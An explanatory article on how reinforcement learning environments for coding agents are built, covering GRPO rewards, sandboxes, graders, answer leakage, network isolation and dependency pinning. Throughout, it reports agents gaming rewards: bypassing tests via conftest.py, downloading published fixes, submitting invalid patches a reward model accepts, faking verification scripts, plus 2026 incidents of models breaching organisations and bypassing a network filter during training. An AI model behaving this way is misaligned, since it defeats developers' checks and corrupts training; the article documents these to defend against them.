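# The work of building a reinforcement learning environment for language-model agents

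## What is a reinforcement learning environment for an agent, and what has to be built?

A reinforcement learning environment for a language-model agent is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score for each attempt. A language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It becomes an agent when another program carries out parts of that text as actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button, and returns the result so that the model can choose its next step. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the weights to make attempts that score well more likely.

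Practice material for reinforcement learning is scarce. Developers could take the text for a model's first training from the internet, but they must build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The current wave of reinforcement learning began with mathematics and coding problems that have checkable answers, which OpenAI used to train its model o1. It has since spread to office software, finance, law and medicine. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that by February 2026 more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, involved reinforcement learning, compared with "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier, according to a product head there.

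### The training loop

The training program picks a task and starts several identical copies of the machine the model will work on. The model attempts the task separately in each copy. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ. One may find the bug at once, while another may edit the wrong file. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the point where the model stops. The grader then turns the outcome of each rollout into a number, called the reward. The grader is either an ordinary program or a second model with a list of criteria. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

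What happens next depends on the training method. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares the rollouts of one task with each other and gives rollout *i* an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

r_i is the reward of that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes 16 rollouts and 3 of them pass. The mean reward is 3/16, or 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √(0.1875 × 0.8125), about 0.39. A passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.1875) / 0.39, about +2.08, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.1875) / 0.39, about −0.48. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the three passing rollouts more probable and the steps in the thirteen failures less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. (Real implementations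 also limit how far a single update can move the model.) A passing rollout gets a larger advantage when passes are rarer. With 1 pass in 16, the passing rollout gets about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26.

If all 16 rollouts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. The rollouts have used compute without improving the model, which is why builders look for tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

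The formula's only input is the reward, so training also reinforces behavior that the grader passes by mistake. If one of the three passing rollouts deleted the failing test instead of fixing the bug, it still gets +2.08, and training makes the model more likely to delete failing tests in the future.

### A bug fix as raw material

Much of the published detail about building environments concerns code and uses five basic programming terms. A repository is the folder that holds a software project and the history of its changes. A commit is one saved state in that history. A pull request is a proposal to merge new commits into the project's main version, usually with a description that other programmers review. A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of the code with a known input and checks the output. A container is an isolated space on a computer with its own files and installed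 software. It starts from a stored file system called a container image, so all containers created from the same image begin in the same state.

Now take a constructed example: a small Python library with a function, `parse_duration`, that should convert a text such as "1h30m" into minutes.

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    number, unit = re.match(r"(\d+)([hm])", text).groups()
    return int(number) * (60 if unit == "h" else 1)
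```

The function reads only the first number and its unit, so `parse_duration("1h30m")` returns 60 instead of 90. A user complains, and a maintainer opens a pull request that makes the function add up every number-and-unit pair and adds a unit test that expects 90. The project merges it. Someone who builds training environments starts from this upstream fix (the fix in the original project).

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
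|---|---|---|
| Environment | The machine state, tools and rules in which an agent acts, together with the tasks and graders built on it | The library and its Python installation, a command line, and every task made from them |
| Task instance | One instruction, one starting state and one grader | "Durations with hours and minutes come out wrong", the code before the fix, and the tests |
| Sandbox | The isolated machine, usually a container, in which an attempt runs | A container with the unfixed library |
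| Grader | The program or model that turns the outcome of an attempt into a reward | A script that runs the tests and returns 1 or 0 |
| Rollout | One complete attempt at a task by a model | The agent reads the code, edits the function and stops |
| Reference solution | A known correct answer; for a code change, the "gold patch" | The maintainer's change to the function |

The meanings of these terms vary outside this table. In traditional reinforcement learning, as Barber and Denain explain in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, the environment includes the reward function and the range of starting states, and a "task" is one starting state. Among people who build environments for language models, some use the word "environment" for a single container with one task and others for a collection of containers with many. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, an open framework for packaging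 environments, defines an environment narrowly as an isolated program that a trainer operates through three calls, `step()`, `reset()` and `state()`. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, uses the word more broadly in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, where it includes the task, the grading rubric and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) adds state management and configuration to that list and calls the grader a "verifier", as many papers do. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts sandboxes and validators as parts of the harness.

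A replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, because restoring a repository to an earlier commit is easy. A price "per environment" can therefore cover one small exercise or a whole simulated office.

### From the fix to a training task

Turning the `parse_duration` fix into something a model can train on takes roughly these jobs, in this order:

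1. Choose the pull request. Check that the licence allows reuse, that the project accepted the change, that the description explains the problem and that the change comes with tests.
2. Rewind the repository to the commit just before the fix, and remove the later history, since it contains the answer.
3. Build the sandbox: a container image with a suitable version of Python, the other packages that the library needs and a command that runs its tests.
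4. Split the pull request. The change to the function becomes the reference solution, which the agent must not see, and the new test goes to the grader.
5. Run all tests before and after applying the reference solution. The test that expects 90 must fail first and pass afterwards (a fail-to-pass test). Older tests, such as one that expects 120 for "2h", must pass both times (pass-to-pass tests).
6. Write the instruction. It has to contain whatever the tests demand, for instance that the answer is in minutes, without giving away the repair.
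7. Write the grader, which runs the tests on the code that the agent leaves behind and returns the reward.
8. Let an existing model attempt the task several times, read the rollouts and note how many pass.
9. Look for ways to earn the reward without doing the job, such as a special case that returns 90 for the exact text "1h30m". Close them and run the earlier checks again.

Software can do much of this work. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that turned GitHub pull requests into SWE-rebench, a large collection of Python tasks with working tests. The pipeline started with about 450,000 pull requests and filtered them. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, and the pipeline ran the tests before and after the fix. Only 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than one in twenty, because most fixes lack something that a task needs.

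Outside programming, there is often no existing fix to build a task from, so people have to invent the material. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, describes a legal example in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on one of their own projects and outline a data room of the emails, messages and files that such a case would produce. Language models help fill it in. Engineers load the result into copies of Google's office programs, and the lawyers write questions about it, along with a rubric that lists what an accurate answer contains. The environment still has a sandbox, an instruction and a grader, but the lawyers' rubric replaces the test suite, and somebody must check that the rubric ranks answers as a lawyer would. Mercor's staff and software do this by scoring about ten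 rollouts and reviewing whether the scores make sense.

### Who builds environments, and what they cost

The industry is secretive, and the best public account of it is based on interviews. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published findings from 18 people at environment startups, leading AI laboratories and "neolabs", which are newer model developers such as Cursor. Nine spoke with them on calls and nine answered in writing. Four other people checked the findings but did not contribute any. The interviewees are anonymous and several sell environments, so their figures are closer to market talk than to financial records.

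Specialised startups do much of the building. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Investors are funding them. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company, was valued at $750 million. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that the backers of the July round included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell environments as well. Their main advantage is that they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire for it. The laboratories also build environments in house, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities private. Software companies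 such as Salesforce would make natural partners because they know the quirks of their own products, though Barber and Denain could only guess at what the existing partnerships involve.

Within a project, software engineers usually build the environment's software, and specialists in the field write the tasks, expected solutions and grading criteria. Barber and Denain's interviewees did not find it especially hard to recruit these specialists, but had more trouble managing them and checking their work, including whether a contractor had simply asked a language model for the answer. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors also spend heavily on private company repositories to use the bugs and fixes in their history as raw material. The finished product may be a ready-made package. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, for example, lists repository tasks in many programming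 languages, each with its environment set-up and automated verifiers.

Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though especially complex software tasks can, in rare cases, reach $20,000. A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, a figure Barber and Denain took from Kourabi and Patel, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product like Slack. If a $20,000 website is used for 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights, which prevent competitors from training on the same material, multiply the price by four or five. That is a steep premium, since a second sale would cost the seller next to nothing, as ChinaTalk observes.

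Foody gave newer numbers from the seller's side in a mid-2026 talk. He used $2,000 as an example price per task and said Mercor's prices range from $50 to $10,000. To illustrate costs, he described a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500 before any margin. He said some laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. That would be $100 million a month at $2,000 each, but he did not say that bulk buyers pay that much. Mercor's range extends both lower and higher than the one from the interviews, so it doesn't clearly show whether the typical task has become cheaper or more expensive.

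Whether $2,000 is a lot depends on what it costs to train on the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) projected in August 2025 that this would be about $2,400 a year later, though people have since repeated the figure as if it had been measured. They assumed rollouts of 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), five times what they were then seeing, and priced them at $15 per million tokens, which was what customers paid for output from the model Grok 4. That makes $7.50 for a rollout and $480 for a group of 64. They then assumed that a laboratory uses each task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. With the shorter rollouts of 2025, the total across all five runs would be $480. The retail price of tokens includes the seller's margin, so a laboratory with idle machines would pay less.

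Foody mentions one actual run that we can check this against. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a model with freely available weights, on 1,800 tasks, and its score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing cost about $500,000, or about $280 a task. That figure should be compared with the $480 for a single run, not the $2,400 for five. The two are fairly close, although Foody gave neither the number of rollouts nor their length.

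Erdil and colleagues argue from their estimate that a developer who will spend $2,400 on running a task should not economize on the task itself, because a poor one wastes the computing as well. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, builds expensive environments, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the basic reasoning is sound, since a task on which every rollout gets the same score costs as much to run as a good one. Still, a good task need not be expensive. Lee cites AutoEnv, a system in which language models write environments for about $4 each, and adds that weak graders are now the obstacle because they would teach wrong behaviour in bulk. Foody argues that a model cannot reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes, so people must write them, with some exceptions in code. He has a commercial interest in this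 claim because he sells those people's work. But he and Lee agree that the difficulty is in scoring what happens in an environment, which remains expensive even though building the environment has become cheap, at least for simple cases.

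## How is the sandbox built, and what must it keep apart?

One container for the `parse_duration` task takes little work to build. Training needs thousands of identical containers at once, and in each one, repairing the function must be the only way to earn the reward. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the service Amazon uses to run such sandboxes. In two weeks, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents, with up to 11,858 running at the same time.

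### Building and running one sandbox

A builder starts from a base image, which contains a small operating system and general tools such as the Python interpreter. The builder then installs the packages that the library needs (choosing their versions is a separate task) and adds the repository, set to the base commit, which is the last one before the fix. A language model can write the set-up commands, as in the SWE-rebench pipeline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and other agent work, describes agents that also run the commands and fix whatever fails.

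The model then needs a way to act. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives its coding agent three tools: one runs shell commands, one views and edits files, and one submits the work. In Amazon's service, a small program inside the sandbox receives each command and passes it to a shell that stays open for the whole rollout. If the agent changes directory or starts a database in the background, its next command runs in the new directory or with the database still running. The service attaches this program to the task image as a read-only folder, without changing the image. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the agent's software and the grading tools in the same way, so they don't have to be installed for every rollout.

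Each sandbox also needs limits on processors, memory and time, or one runaway test suite would slow down the other sandboxes on the same machine. Yan and colleagues usually allow two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory. One type of machine in their cluster has enough processors for 46 such sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. A sandbox keeps its share even while idle, and in sampled rollouts, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action.

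Limits on rollout length also affect the reward. Song and colleagues stop a rollout after 5,400 seconds, 150 turns or 108,000 tokens of context. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts hit a limit before the agent submitted anything and received zero reward, although about 24% of these had already fixed the bug. The team therefore began grading the code the agent had left, at half the normal reward. If the container fails to start, they exclude the rollout from the training update because the model didn't cause the failure.

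Starting thousands of sandboxes strains the cluster because requests come in bursts. In one group of Amazon's runs, the average was 1.8 new sandboxes per second, but two runs that started together requested 132 in one second. The service spaces out such requests, spreads them over many machines and checks that each sandbox responds before an agent gets it. In a test with 10,000 requests, half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. A sandbox can start much faster from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory. *Readie* (2026), a study of sandboxes for code that AI agents write, measured start times of 0.29 to 0.42 seconds with this method.

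The safest way to reset a sandbox is to delete it and start another from the same image. Reusing a sandbox means undoing everything the last user changed. `git reset` and `git clean` are not enough, because they restore files in the repository but leave installed packages, files in the home directory and running processes alone. Yan and colleagues make reuse optional and limit it to grading sandboxes. Their service records the original state of those packages, files and processes, restores it after each use, and retires the sandbox after at most eight uses.

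Abandoned sandboxes complicate teardown. If a training program stops waiting for a slow request and sends another, the first sandbox may still start, even though no request needs it. In one stress test, 5,904 abandoned sandboxes remained until the whole job shut down. The service now waits for every creation to finish, then either keeps the late sandbox for another request or deletes it.

### Image layers

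Much of the delay in starting a sandbox comes from downloading its image. An image consists of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. A machine that has downloaded a layer can reuse it for every other image that contains it.

If 1,000 tasks each have an image with 1 GB of operating system and tools, 200 MB of packages and 20 MB of source code (invented but plausible sizes), storing the images separately takes 1,220 GB. If they share the bottom layer, which holds the operating system and tools, they take 1 + 1,000 × 0.22 = 221 GB. If the tasks also come from only ten projects, and all tasks from one project can use the same packages, the total falls to 1 + 10 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 23 GB.

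Real collections differ by even more. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. SWE-Gym has one image for each of its 2,400 tasks and takes up 6 TB, or 2.5 GB per task. In SWE-smith, many tasks share an image, and 50,000 tasks take up 295 GB, or 5.9 MB per task.

Changing one build step forces the builder to repeat the steps after it, so Reflection puts the operating system and language tools in the bottom layers and the source code, which changes most often, at the top. It gives the same base images to the vendors who sell it tasks, so that their images share layers with its own. Its sandboxes run on more than 20 clusters in four regions, so it also tries to avoid downloading the same layer everywhere. A program on each machine fetches common base images in advance, and Reflection sends repeated attempts at a task to the same clusters where possible. It reports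 no measured gain from this routing.

Lazy loading goes further by starting the container before its image has arrived and fetching files when a program first opens them. This can help because most of an image goes unread. Reflection cites measurements from another system, DSec, in which containers read only 4.2% to 13.3% of their image data. However, lazy loading moves part of the wait from sandbox startup to the agent's first commands. Du and colleagues also use it, but Yan and colleagues decided against it because every machine would need an extra component.

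### Agent and grader

The simplest way to score a rollout is to run the tests in the sandbox as soon as the agent stops, but the agent has controlled that machine and may have changed the test program or the expected results. Pytest, the usual test program for Python, automatically loads any `conftest.py` file it finds among the tests. Yan and colleagues report that an earlier agent used such a file to bypass the tests. In the `parse_duration` task, a few lines in that file could make the failing test count as a pass while the function still returned 60.

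The remedy is to score the submission in a fresh sandbox. Amazon's training program compares the agent's files with the base commit and saves the differences as a patch, leaving out test-configuration files. It then starts a second sandbox from the original image and applies the patch, so none of the agent's other changes to the first sandbox carry over. Finally, it adds the official tests and runs them.

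The first command-line tasks Reflection generated followed an older format in which the grader ran on the agent's machine. Reflection found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and moved the grader to a separate runtime. It does not say how many rollouts cheated before or after the move, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but the `conftest.py` case shows that the danger is real.

A fresh sandbox does not stop every attack, since the submitted code still has to run there. Reflection therefore has a second model read the submissions that pass and gives zero reward to those it classifies as hacks. The grading sandbox also needs protection from other machines. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated container on their cluster could send commands into sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, because nothing checked the sender. In a grading sandbox, such commands could have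 changed the reward. Every sandbox now requires its own secret token.

The second machine must also run the tests under the same conditions the builder used to check them. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with a reference solution. When Yan and colleagues graded those solutions under different conditions, the verdict varied for 15 of them, and 11 of those verdicts changed when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. The service now checks network access, processor and memory limits, user account and time zone before it runs any tests.

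### Agent and answer

When a task is made from an old bug fix, copies of the published fix can end up inside the sandbox. One may remain in the repository's later commits. Building the sandbox can also leave a copy behind. When a builder applies the reference solution to check that the tests pass, Python may save a compiled version of the corrected function in a cache folder. If the builder restores the old source code but forgets to delete the cache, an agent can use it to work out the fix.

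Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the company's latest models, sets out a clean-up procedure for coding tasks:

1. Delete build logs, grader output and leftover patches.
2. Delete compiled programs and bytecode that the project generated.
3. Clean any cache that may contain the solution, including caches outside the repository, but keep the third-party packages that the agent needs to rebuild the project offline.
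4. Keep the Git history up to the base commit, and delete later commits along with the references that point to them.

After this, an adversarial agent searches for leaks that the procedure missed. Xiaomi also instructs the working agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

Song and colleagues leave the Git history in place but block `git log` and `git show`, and an agent that tries either gets a warning. This is weaker than deleting the commits, because other Git commands can print whatever is still on the disk. Some projects need their history, for instance to work out a version number during installation. Du and colleagues hide the history while the agent works and restore it when grading requires it.

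Tasks without a published fix can also leak their answers. Reflection creates some of these tasks by having an agent remove a working feature from a repository, then asking the model to write it again. The original code is the answer, so the builders regenerate any files derived from it and scan the image for copies of the removed code and tests.

### Agent and network

The sandbox must keep the agent from downloading the answer as well as from finding it on disk. Xiaomi describes five rollouts in which an agent looked for a published fix, and the agent used the network in all five.

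| Project and task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| pytest: fix imports that break on Windows because paths become lower-case | Installed a newer release and read its source code |
| Astropy: correct a misleading error about a missing column | Downloaded the source file from the project's GitHub page |
| Matplotlib: stop `ax.clear()` from restoring hidden ticks on shared axes | Copied the latest repository and read the relevant file |
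| Django: make a form field respect its required subfields | Read the change history attached to the bug report |
| Sphinx: remove a spurious return type from class documentation | Listed newer releases to find one that might contain the fix |

The pytest case is awkward because installing a package is a normal part of programming. Song and colleagues leave the network open for that reason, and their ban on two Git commands would not have stopped any of these five rollouts. Their training may therefore have rewarded some copied fixes.

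Xiaomi instead isolates the container from the network, so its clean-up has to preserve the packages for offline use. Reflection allows some traffic but filters it for each sandbox. It can redirect a package request to an internal copy of the package registry or to a chosen snapshot. A snapshot from before the fix would not contain the newer release. Reflection also logs the requests so that staff can trace them to a sandbox.

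The agent must not be able to change these rules. Du and colleagues put them under the control of a separate container with higher privileges. Amazon installs them before the agent starts and blocks all outgoing traffic except replies. Together with the protection against incoming commands, this raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. In one check, Yan and colleagues found that all six sandboxes labeled as cut off from the internet could still reach it. The software that created them had attached the label without installing the rules. The service now refuses the label when the software does not install the rules.

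Network rules don't protect the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary containers on one machine share. A flaw in it could let an agent out of its container. Yan and colleagues accept this risk and do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. Reflection began with gVisor, which puts its own layer between the container and the kernel, but some complex tasks did not run properly on it. Reflection moved those tasks to Kata Containers, which give each sandbox a small virtual machine.

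Failures of isolation affected real systems in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. It later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, paused other tool-using work with its most capable models, and said it would add safeguards before resuming training.

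### Designs for large numbers of sandboxes

The usual design runs real containers on dedicated machines. Song and colleagues spread about 13,000 images over several servers without graphics processors, and send each request to the server that holds the image for that task. The model runs elsewhere, so a crashed container does not interrupt it. Reinforcement learning in these containers raised their larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%. Because the tests actually run, the reward is as reliable as the tests. This design takes a lot of storage and administration. At 2.5 GB per image, the average in SWE-Gym, 13,000 images would take up about 32 TB.

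Yuan and colleagues replace containers with a private folder for each task, and use two features of the Linux kernel to confine the agent to it. A mount namespace gives the agent's processes their own view of the attached file systems, and `chroot` makes the private folder look like the top of the disk. Instead of a container image, the system stores a compressed archive of the repository and its Python packages, and unpacks it at the start. The archives for SWE-smith take up 13.5 GB instead of 295 GB, and those for SWE-bench Verified 89 GB instead of 605 GB. In one training run, the average set-up time fell from 89 to 24 seconds. Models trained this way scored within one percentage point of those trained in containers in each of three comparisons.

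The advantage in speed depends on how many sandboxes share a machine:

| Sandboxes | Machines | Set-up with containers | Set-up without | Rollout with containers | Rollout without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s | 350 s | 228 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s | 361 s | 236 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s | 431 s | 551 s |
| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s | 416 s | 259 s |

When one machine runs 256 sandboxes, unpacking that many archives at once overloads its disk and processors, and rollouts become slower than with containers. Adding a second machine makes them faster than with containers again.

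The savings also come with reduced coverage, since only about 20,000 of the 50,000 SWE-smith tasks worked with the default installation commands, and Yuan and colleagues dropped the rest from training. When they graded the same SWE-bench Verified patches with their system and with containers, their system accepted 7 patches from one model and 11 from another that the container tests rejected. They attribute these mismatches to known technical limits. For example, they had decided to ignore unexplained test failures in nine tasks. They also warn that the isolation is too weak for untrusted or potentially malicious code, which is a serious restriction because an agent in training may try anything that earns reward.

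*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the project's code. A simple sandbox still carries out file operations such as searching and editing. When the agent runs a program, a language model predicts what the program would print, and when the agent submits its patch, another model predicts the test report and the reward. Because the team did not have to make each old project run, they could collect 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories. They still needed real containers to record training examples for the two predictors, which also need their own graphics processors. The model that predicts program output also receives the reference solution. The agent cannot see this solution, but the predicted output could in principle contain hints of it.

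The simulated environment's predictions are good enough to train on. A model trained on 5,700 of its rollouts solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number from real containers. But when Sun and colleagues gave a fixed agent predicted output instead of real output, then ran the real tests on its patches, its success rate fell from 68.4% to 60.2%.

The predicted rewards are a bigger concern. The best reward model agreed with the real tests 77% of the time, and 22% of the patches it accepted were wrong. Reinforcement learning with a smaller version raised the agent's score from 52% to 55%, but only because that version wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Sun and colleagues used a reward model that gave verdicts without written reasoning, the rollouts suddenly became much shorter after about 20 training steps because the agent had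 learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model accepted.

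## How are dependencies found and pinned?

The sandbox for the `parse_duration` task must contain the library's dependencies, the other software it needs to run. The usual install command often fails on a commit that is several years old, because the packages around the code have changed and nobody kept a full list of what was on the original developer's machine. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites GitTaskBench, a benchmark that gave agents repositories without a working environment. In 65% of cases the agents could not build one, so they never reached the actual task.

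### Where the requirements are

Some of a project's dependencies are listed in its manifest, a file that names the packages it needs. The rest may be in the README, the build scripts, the settings for automatic tests or comments in the source code. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system that builds environments automatically, points out that these sources are often incomplete and sometimes contradict each other.

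Manifests often leave out system libraries, which belong to the operating system rather than to Python or another language. A developer whose laptop already has the library sees no error and has no reason to list it. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Rust's build tool would not run because the file `libgcc_s.so.1` was missing. Running `apk add libgcc` fixed the problem. *DeployBench* (2026) notes that research code can also depend on a particular graphics driver.

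Packages can also conflict with the base image or with each other. A precompiled package may need a newer glibc (the C library that most Linux programs use) than the base image contains. Two packages may need incompatible versions of the same library, and the workaround may not be in either package's documentation.

### Install, run, read the error, revise

Suppose that the `parse_duration` library also uses NumPy and SciPy, two packages for numerical work, and that its manifest names them without versions. The set-up might go like this:

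1. The builder installs the latest NumPy. The tests stop because the code uses the name `np.float`, which NumPy removed in version 1.24.
2. The builder asks for NumPy 1.23.5 instead. The base image has Python 3.12, and this older release has no ready-compiled file for it. The installer tries to compile NumPy from source and fails.
3. The builder switches to a base image with Python 3.11, and NumPy 1.23.5 installs. Installing the latest SciPy then upgrades NumPy again, which brings back the first error.
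4. The builder requests NumPy 1.23.5 and a SciPy release from the same period in one command. The tests now run. The one that expects 90 fails, as it should before the fix.

Each attempt reveals only the errors the program reaches, so the builder can't list all the problems in advance. The builder must also know when to stop, because the last failure is the bug the agent will have to fix. Li and colleagues normally don't give their set-up agent a file-editing tool, so that it doesn't repair the bug along with the installation.

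The simplest automated pipeline, from *SWE-rebench* (2025), uses a language model to write the installation instructions and revise them if they fail. RepoLaunch, built by Li and colleagues at Microsoft, instead lets agents work inside the container. One agent reads the repository and chooses a base image. A second uses a command line and web search to install and compile the project, with a limit of 60 steps on Linux. A third checks that most tests pass, and a fourth reduces the command history to a short list that works. This costs about $1.70 per repository on average and $2.68 for C and C++, which have more varied build tools.

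An agent can save time by reusing work from earlier set-ups. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of finished environments and, for a new task, looks for one built for the same version of the project. If there is none, it takes the environment from the closest later version, because newer environments usually still support older code, and then repairs whatever fails. With the model Kimi K2, the complete system took 3,339 seconds per task, compared with 6,356 for an earlier system. EnvPilot reuses advice instead of whole environments. Its memory started with 667 short notes from past set-ups, each consisting of a problem, an explanation and a command.

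### Pinning

The original manifest will not preserve a working combination of package versions. A line such as `numpy>=1.20` allows any later version, so the same command may install different software next month. To avoid this, builders pin the dependencies, which means fixing their exact versions.

A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the packages that those packages need. It usually contains a hash of each package file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If someone replaces a package file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. A lock file normally covers the packages of one language and leaves out system libraries.

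Many old projects have no lock file. For these, the builder can freeze the package index, the catalogue the installer downloads from, at the date of the base commit. The installer then ignores later releases, so `numpy>=1.20` installs the version a developer would have got that day. The Python installer uv has an option for this, `--exclude-newer`, and the Linux distribution Debian keeps dated snapshots of its system packages. A frozen index is still a guess at what the developer used, because they may not have updated their packages for a year.

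Base images need pinning too. `python:3.11` is a tag, and its publisher moves it to a new image with every update. An image digest is a hash of the image itself, so it always refers to the same image.

Finally, the builder can keep offline copies of all package files. These protect the task against deleted releases and network failures, and they are necessary if the agent has to reinstall something in a sandbox without internet access. A Dockerfile, the text file with the steps for building an image, can combine a digest, a lock file and offline copies:

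```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11-slim@sha256:<digest>
COPY wheels/ /wheels/
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip install --no-index --find-links=/wheels \
    --require-hashes -r requirements.lock
```

`wheels` is the folder with the offline copies, and `--no-index` stops the installer from looking anywhere else.

The builder can also save the finished image and start every sandbox from it, which freezes the system libraries as well. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes doing this for all the environments the team built from pull requests. The recipe remains useful because someone may later need to replace a package or support another type of processor. Some projects also must be recompiled after the agent edits them, so RepoLaunch saves a separate set of rebuild commands and tests them before it accepts the environment.

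Pinning every file in an image does not stop the date from changing. If a test uses a security certificate that expires in March, or assumes that some year is still in the future, it will start to fail when that date arrives unless the builder also sets the sandbox's clock.

### Failures that raise no error

A set-up can finish without an error and still lack a package that some tests need. Developers often mark tests that need an optional package so that pytest skips them when it is missing, and pytest still reports success. If it skips the `parse_duration` test that expects 120 for "2h", the grader never checks whole hours, and an agent that breaks their parsing can still earn the reward. The builder should notice if pytest skips the test that expects 90, because that is the fail-to-pass test, which must fail before the fix and pass after it.

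Cheng and colleagues warn about such skipped tests, and about wrong package versions and missing programs that cause problems in only one part of the software. A good defence is to record each test's result by name and compare the list with the expected one, rather than relying on the overall pass or fail result. For each repository, RepoLaunch writes a small program that extracts this list from the test output. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues for three levels of success, the highest of which requires the project's main program to run.

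An agent that builds environments can also fake the check. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a script that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. Some scripts searched the source files for the text of the fix instead of running the code, so they would have rejected a correct solution with different wording. The team added a second model that inspects each script during construction and makes the agent try again when it finds this shortcut. On their benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 85.0% of cases when such scripts counted as successes and in 77.8% when they did not.

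Flaky tests are harder to notice because they usually pass. A test may depend on timing, random numbers, the order in which the tests run, or a website that is sometimes slow, and pinning the packages doesn't remove any of these causes.

Small failure rates add up when a solution has to pass every test. Suppose that a grader runs 40 tests, and that each fails for no good reason 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a correct solution passes all of them is

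0.995^40 ≈ 0.818

so the grader rejects about 18% of correct solutions. If all 16 rollouts of a task are correct, about three will receive no reward on average. Under the GRPO formula, 16 equal rewards would have left the model unchanged. With three false rejections, the 13 accepted rollouts get an advantage of about +0.48 and the three rejected ones about −2.08. Training then makes the steps in three correct solutions less likely, for reasons that have nothing to do with the code.

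The reference solution also has an 82% chance of passing on the first try, so builders repeat the validation runs before they accept a task. They can delete the flaky tests they find, but then the grader checks less. They can also rerun each failed test once and count it as passed if the rerun succeeds. In the example, this lowers the share of correct solutions that are rejected from 18% to about 0.1%. Rerunning helps less if the failures have a shared cause, such as an overloaded machine, and it makes a wrong solution that works only some of the time more likely to pass.

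### How well agents do this work

Cheng and colleagues tested their system EnvAgent on their own benchmark, EnvBench. (An older benchmark, *EnvBench* (2025), has the same name but covers 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java and related languages.) Their benchmark contains 54 repositories in seven languages, 21 from published research and 33 from well-known software projects. The team wrote a list of requirements for each repository by hand, and these lists contain 2,108 weighted checks in total. Of these, 579 cover the files and declared dependencies, 863 cover the installed tools and settings, and 665 cover whether commands such as the build and the tests succeed. The remaining check starts a container from beginning to end.

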